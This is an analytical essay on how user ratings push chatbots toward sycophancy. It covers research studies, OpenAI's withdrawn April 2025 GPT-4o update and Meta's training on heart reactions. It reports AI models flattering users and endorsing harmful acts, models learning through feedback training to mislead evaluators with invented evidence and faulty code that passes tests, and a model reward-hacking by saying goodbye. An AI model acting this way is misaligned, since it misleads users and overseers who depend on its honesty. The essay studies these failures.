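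Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. (These are probably percentage points, since the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate.) The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had picked only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work.

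The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the difference endorsement made, in points on a seven-point scale.

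| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

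Endorsement raised rated quality by 9 to 15%, trust by 6 to 9% and willingness to return by about 13%. It reduced willingness to repair the conflict by 10 to 28%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the endorsing model was better.

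The imagined disputes are the clearer evidence of preference pressure, because a large group of strangers had condemned the endorsed conduct. In the live chats nobody knew who had been right, and some participants may have had good reason to mark down a chatbot that blamed them. Asking for their reasons would not have settled whether they did, since participants often described the models that endorsed their conduct as "objective" or "fair".

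Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. They had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, where 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or an impartial chatbot. People rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognizing their strengths (0.73), but not for practical advice. Another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood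 them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

Over three weeks of regular conversations, participants kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. The disapproving replies may therefore have made people more contrite, which could explain some of the gap in willingness to apologize that Cheng and colleagues found.

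### What older preference data rewarded

Researchers had suspected for years that human ratings encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in preference pairs that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was funnier and which agreed better with the user's views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice:

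chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₂₃*f*₂₃

Each *f* is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie. Each *a* is a weight the researchers estimated from the data. The strongest features raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

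Six points is a weak preference, but training on a score gap of 0.24 with a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds that the model agrees by about 11, unless the reward for truthfulness cancelled the gap.

But agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In data from the same Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when users made valid factual claims, but only 3.4 when they made invalid moral claims. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore a preference for agreeing with users who were right, although a reward model trained on such data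 may still learn to favour agreement in general.

The results varied greatly with who was rating. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena votes. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from five countries, it was −2.3, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The researchers suggest that Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment raters were thinking more explicitly about values. The Arena result fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where the people rating answers about moral disputes were also users rather than outside judges.

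### Wrong answers that people cannot check

People can also approve of a false answer only because they can't tell it is false. Another experiment in the 2023 paper shows how easily this is confused with a preference for flattery. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to a user who believed each one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction is a poor answer even when it is true. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

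Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. A likely reason they sometimes chose the false answer is that they found it persuasive, since it was not written to flatter them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in isolation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgments,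 and neither had an opinion for the model to flatter.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
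| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers. On the reading task, people judged the trained models' answers about as accurately as they would have by chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote but failed the full set.

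A later review casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again, the newer model learned little, but it didn't reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy.

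They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The errors they found explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but people still approved of most of the wrong answers on the reading task. A reward model that can't see the passage is much like a chatbot user who rates a summary of a report they haven't read.

It matters whether a rater was flattered or fooled by a false argument, because a second rater with no stake in the question will be fooled by the same argument unless they also have more time, the source text or better tests.

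### When people notice flattery

People easily recognize strong flattery when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. People don't always trust flattery less when they recognize it, but past some point more flattery stops increasing trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies with five levels of validation. Perceived sycophancy rose from the most critical replies to the most flattering, while trust and perceived competence followed a non-linear pattern.

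Ratings can even fall when a chatbot becomes more flattering. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 economic tasks, such as dividing money or choosing investments, with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's initial leaning. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, this gap rose to 59 points. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found its sycophancy about average, so they suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best.

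That would fit with the other experiments if people like validation only up to a point. The subject probably matters too, since advice on an investment task doesn't involve reassuring people that they were right in a family quarrel.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what users do outside experiments by analysing 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The forum's users had complained loudly about a flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. Some users spotted flattery by its stock phrases, such as opening praise for an ordinary question. Others tested for it by proposing a deliberately bad business plan, asking the same question with a different slant, or giving the same prompt to a rival chatbot.

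Not all users objected to sycophancy, and some who were isolated or in distress said the validation had helped them. By a rough count of emotional words, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 10% was positive. The researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so these figures don't show how many ChatGPT users notice sycophancy.

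The users who did object often wrote standing instructions asking for criticism, skipped over the compliments or moved to another chatbot. They could do any of these without giving a thumbs-down, so a developer who looks only at votes could miss much of the dislike. The developer would also lose the votes of users who leave.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, some of them under a banner warning about its sycophancy. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not change its influence on them. Similarly, in one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its endorsement affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

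### When ratings are informative

Ratings are most reliable when a failure is obvious to the person rating. A user can see that a program crashes, that a reply is in the wrong language or that one of three requested items is missing. A complaint about such a failure is good evidence of a defect, but approval is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the programs, yet they still misjudged 45.7% of those the model wrote after its training. A rating's reliability depends on whether the rater checked the part of the answer that was likely to fail.

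Users rating personal advice often have no evidence to check it against at the time. Those who ask for a moral verdict on their own conduct usually describe only their side of the dispute, and in the 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, they rarely pushed back on the verdict. Evidence sometimes comes later, as when users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs afterward, so the harm could have been absent from a later rating too.

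Votes on contested opinions are also hard to use, because a user who prefers an agreeable answer may be expressing a legitimate view, and no expert can mark the vote as mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that on contested moral claims, agreement had an advantage of 14.7 points in the Anthropic data and 19.6 on Chatbot Arena, but only 3.3 in Community Alignment. A model trained on any of these datasets would learn how much that dataset's raters like to be agreed with.

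Long answers combine several of these problems, because a single vote has to cover claims the user checked, claims they couldn't check and paragraphs they never read.

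## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to be "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged them. Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential.

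OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which covered the training and the review. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. The accounts agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the flattery and how far back it went.

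### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

An update to ChatGPT usually combines many small changes, which OpenAI tests separately and then merges into a single model that it evaluates for release. The changes considered for the April update included better use of user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

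Engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tried the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety tests on some users. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in these A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits had become an important measure by then. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and Nick Turley, who oversaw the April update, recalled that some colleagues had asked why it would matter.

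Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's own account is milder. The company acknowledges that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. The difference still matters because overruling a specific objection is harder to excuse than overruling a vague one.

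No other check was likely to stop the release. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and a positive user response against the impressions of a few experienced staff, and it chose to follow the user response. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.

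Some critics saw the update as part of a wider pattern of haste. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report from earlier that month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Running the same tests for longer would not have measured flattery, so the cuts explain little about this update, though the complaint about OpenAI may be fair.

### How the new signals outweighed the old one

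OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not explained what the primary signal measures or how heavily it weighted any of the signals. But other changes can outweigh the primary signal even if it penalizes flattery exactly as before.

Here is an invented example. On prompts that invite flattery, a candid answer starts with a combined score 0.10 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.06. Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, but they can change which answers score well, so suppose that each reduces the lead by 0.03. The model flatters 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and beta, the price of drifting from the starting model, is 0.05. The exponential formula for the best solution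 then gives these results:

| Changes in the update | Lead of the candid answer | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 5% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.04 | 16% |
| Memory only | 0.07 | 10% |
| Fresher data only | 0.07 | 10% |
| All three | −0.02 | 39% |

The candid answer stays ahead after any one of the three changes, and someone reviewing them separately might accept a little more flattery in return for better memory or more recent knowledge. Together, the changes put the flattering answer ahead. Adding up the separate increases would predict a rate of about 24%, but the actual rate is 39%, so even a careful reviewer could underestimate the combined effect.

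Of the three changes, the thumbs signal has the most evidence against it. The Times reports that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was less certain about memory, which it said made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory may do this because a model that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data could have contributed, and its posts do not describe the experiments needed to separate the effects of the combined changes.

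OpenAI also defended the votes, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is probably true. But even if most thumbs-down votes are corrective feedback, the votes as a whole can still favor agreement, because the pressure to please also comes from thumbs-up votes and from flattered users not complaining.

### Why the A/B test could not reveal the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions of the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Because HH's training had rewarded thumbs-up votes, HH was likely to win on these measures whether it had become more useful or only more flattering.

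Suppose OpenAI had put the chance that HH's appeal was mostly flattery at 20% (all the numbers here are invented). If a flattering model and a better model would each win the A/B test 90% of the time, a win leaves that chance at 20%, however many users take part. Now suppose expert testers would call a flattering model "off" 60% of the time and a better model "off" only 10% of the time. Their objection multiplies the odds of flattery by six, from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which raises the chance to 60%. A few testers' unease can be better evidence than any number of user votes if the votes would have come out the same either way.

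That conclusion depends on the testers' track record. If they also objected to 30% of sound models, perhaps because they disliked any change of tone, their objection would raise the chance that HH was flawed only from 20% to 33%. OpenAI has not published how often its vibe checks had been right before, and a company that let a small team veto every update it disliked would be training on that team's taste. OpenAI would have done better to hold HH back for a few days and measure the flattery directly.

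An A/B test can detect sycophancy, because random assignment allows a fair comparison of two models. The problem with OpenAI's test was what it measured. OpenAI could have randomly sampled answers from both versions and had people or an LLM judge grade them for sycophancy without seeing the users' votes. It did something similar a few months later with GPT-5.

Return visits seem more demanding than a thumbs-up as a measure, because a user has to come back after the momentary pleasure has passed. But an eagerness to keep talking, one of the things Model Behavior disliked in HH, could raise return visits directly. OpenAI had recently worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy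 use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more, but it's a good reason not to count each extra visit as a benefit.

Serious harm was also too rare to show up in an average. After the release of GPT-5 that August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users on each side would have 70 such people in the old model's group. If a worse model raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the test could easily miss it, because chance alone would often produce a difference that large. And in April OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it would have had no count to compare.

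Feedback from outside the rating system finally exposed the problem with HH. The A/B testers had liked it, but when everyone got it, the most vocal users hated it. One plausible reason is that a person in an A/B test sees only a few compliments and may take them as deserved, whereas people comparing screenshots can see that the model praises everyone. The soggy cereal cafe worked as a test because the user already knew the right answer and wanted to see whether the model would give it.

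### The rollback, and the version that came back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to fully restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI published the second post on May 2.

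OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and say it was sycophantic too. Altman had suggested as much when he wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back any further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. Returning to a version without the flattery would have meant giving up those improvements as well.

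GG also makes the cause harder to explain. According to OpenAI, the additional signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes was new in the April 25 update, so it can't explain why the March version flattered people. The programmer Simon Willison, in his note on OpenAI's second post, was surprised that the company hadn't used the votes this way earlier, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first post described this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so outsiders can't tell from the two posts exactly what changed in April.

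Later reporting suggests an older source of pressure. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that a shift toward one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the longer text of their Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

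Early versions of GPT-4o with heavy LUPO training barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The gap between votes and test scores, which OpenAI had noticed well before HH, shows that something other than better reasoning was winning votes. It doesn't prove flattery, since people also vote for clear writing and a pleasant tone, which science tests don't measure.

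Many people used the model that OpenAI restored that spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. HH, the withdrawn update, was available for only a few days, so it alone can't account for any part ChatGPT played in conversations that lasted for weeks or months.

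### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI promised many changes in the two posts. It would treat behavior problems as grounds to block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an alpha phase before launch. It would also weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

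Of OpenAI's promises, the one to test for sycophancy is the easiest to check. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that August, OpenAI says it graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

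These are large improvements, and the A/B figures come from real conversations. But if a similar grader was used for both the training reward and the later measurements, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. HH similarly did well on approval because it had been trained on approval. An independent measure would show whether this happened with GPT-5, and outside evidence is mixed. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*, an opinion piece, cites an early study in which GPT-5 encouraged people to turn to friends, family or professionals less often than the old version did.

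OpenAI's later tests focus on distress and dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. In 2026 it introduced long simulated conversations to test for emotional reliance and other problems, because some emerge only after many exchanges. These tests cover a failure that a single vote can't capture, but they don't replace a sycophancy score, because a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no separate section on sycophancy in its contents list, so outsiders will find it harder to follow the trend since GPT-5.

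The same system card describes a good use of corrective feedback. OpenAI built a test set from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and an LLM judge with web access checked new models' answers. The larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 60% fewer factual errors on this set than its predecessor. Because the judge decides whether answers in the flagged conversations are false, a user annoyed by a true answer can't teach the model to change it. The method misses errors that users never noticed, and OpenAI used two other sets of prompts alongside it.

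It is harder to check whether behavior now blocks releases, because system cards describe models that OpenAI released and are a poor source on versions it rejected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. These are a stronger version of the same principle, but OpenAI introduced them along with other safeguards against a model with dangerous hacking abilities, which is a very different risk from flattery.

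The August 2026 release is a closer comparison with April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had chosen to be difficult, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with policy, a significant drop from the previous model's 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a reassuring online result more weight than a warning, but this time the online result measured the harm itself rather than users' approval. OpenAI also committed to investigating why the online and simulated results differed.

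On long-term satisfaction, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent and clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. But OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and HH had done well on daily returns. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise.

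By late 2026, people still disagreed about whether the problem had gone. Some users complained that September that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but a reporter's five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise. A Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time found that nearly half disappear, on average 16 months after researchers first describe them. According to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a tendency to go along with users was one of three weaknesses that had grown. The study covered language models in general, so it doesn't show what happened to ChatGPT.

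### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and protested. One told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Within days Altman agreed to let paying users keep GPT-4o and said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding for how long (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer while trying not to bring back sycophancy, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*.

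Part of the complaint was about how OpenAI had handled the change, and that part was reasonable. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Altman later told Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up in the rollout". He also said that only a very small percentage of users had such relationships with a model. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

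OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to users. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo. According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump.

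OpenAI told the Journal, in the text that Low reposted, that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. These measures may be enough, but the 5% target still gives anyone choosing between two versions a reason to prefer the one that people return to, as OpenAI did when it chose HH. Altman's December memo also asked for more personalization, which in ChatGPT draws on past conversations. When OpenAI extended personalization in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on the chatbot.

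OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but let some business customers keep using it in custom chatbots until April. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people. But free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August 2025, so the 0.1% understates how many people would have picked it if they could.

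Those who protested had a serious argument that the wish for a warm assistant is a personal preference, like the wish for shorter answers, and that the mistake in April 2025 was to impose one group's preference on everyone. Adults choose their friends, books and therapists partly for warmth, and OpenAI now speaks of "treating adults like adults". Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought people who are socially ostracized or neurodivergent could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also warned that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

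OpenAI now lets users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, so those who want a plainer assistant can have one. But these settings don't protect users from their own choices. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking are the most vulnerable to constant validation, and such a person may sincerely choose the warmest setting and keep returning to it.

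If people missed GPT-4o's warmth, their protest was a legitimate request, because OpenAI can supply warmth in a model that still corrects them, but if they missed being told that they were right, it was preference pressure, however sincere. The protests and usage figures don't show which they missed, because GPT-4o offered both. OpenAI could use the warmth setting to test this directly, by giving the model the same false claims at each level of warmth and counting how often it corrects them.

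## How Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions

Meta has published far more than OpenAI about training a chatbot on its users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Meta AI to earn more heart emoji, and reports the weights, the results and some of the odd behavior that followed.

Reward models usually learn from paid expert annotators who compare answers according to a company's guidelines. Han and colleagues object that these annotators may not want what users want. An annotator can judge whether a packing list is clear, but isn't going on the trip. The researchers therefore propose learning from the people who use the chatbot. This is a good argument when the question is what users find useful, but users, unlike annotators, have a personal stake in being flattered.

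### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a message and pick a reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. They then fitted a regression to predict retention from first-day reactions, with controls such as the number of prompts each user sent that day.

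A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages a user gave a heart to corresponded to 1.08 times the odds of retention. The same increase corresponded to 1.05 times the odds for thumbs-up and 0.93 times for thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 10 more points of hearts would correspond to about 31.6% staying.

Users give this reaction to about 0.1% of messages, so a difference of ten points is about a hundred times the usual rate. The most successful version of the chatbot raised the rate to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the same relationship held for such small changes, this increase would keep only about five more users in every 100,000. The regression doesn't show that hearts have this effect, because a person who enjoys the first day is likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

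Thumbs-down predicted leaving almost as strongly as hearts predicted staying, since multiplying the odds by 0.93 is nearly the same as dividing them by 1.08. Meta could have trained on thumbs-down, but it chose hearts, which don't distinguish a false answer from a dull but correct one because neither gets a heart.

### The reward model and the three chatbots

Han and colleagues collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised the share of examples with one to 10%. They then trained a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict *p*, the chance of a heart. The penalty for each example was −log *p* if the reply had a heart and −log(1 − *p*) if it didn't, so training treated the absence of a heart as evidence against the reply. The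 resulting reward model, called P[Love], scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

A heart applies to a single answer, whereas reward models usually learn from preference pairs. To see whether this mattered, Han and colleagues took preference pairs that Anthropic had published, discarded one answer from each at random, and trained a reward model on the remaining answers. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs. But the test left out the main difficulty with hearts, which is that the earlier conversation strongly predicts them, because a contented user who is about to leave is more likely to give one. In the test, each prompt was equally likely to keep its better or its worse answer, so the label could not be predicted from the prompt alone.

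Meta then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Meta compared the trained versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

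| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged but shrink the losses to about 1% and 2%. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the standard formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that a typical baseline answer has about a 56% chance of being preferred by the helpfulness model to a typical aggressive one, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

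The two versions trained on hearts changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and it kept saying goodbye as the user typed more. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But in one of their own examples, the moderate version replies to a user who has just said hello by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

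This came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave, when the last message is often a farewell. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

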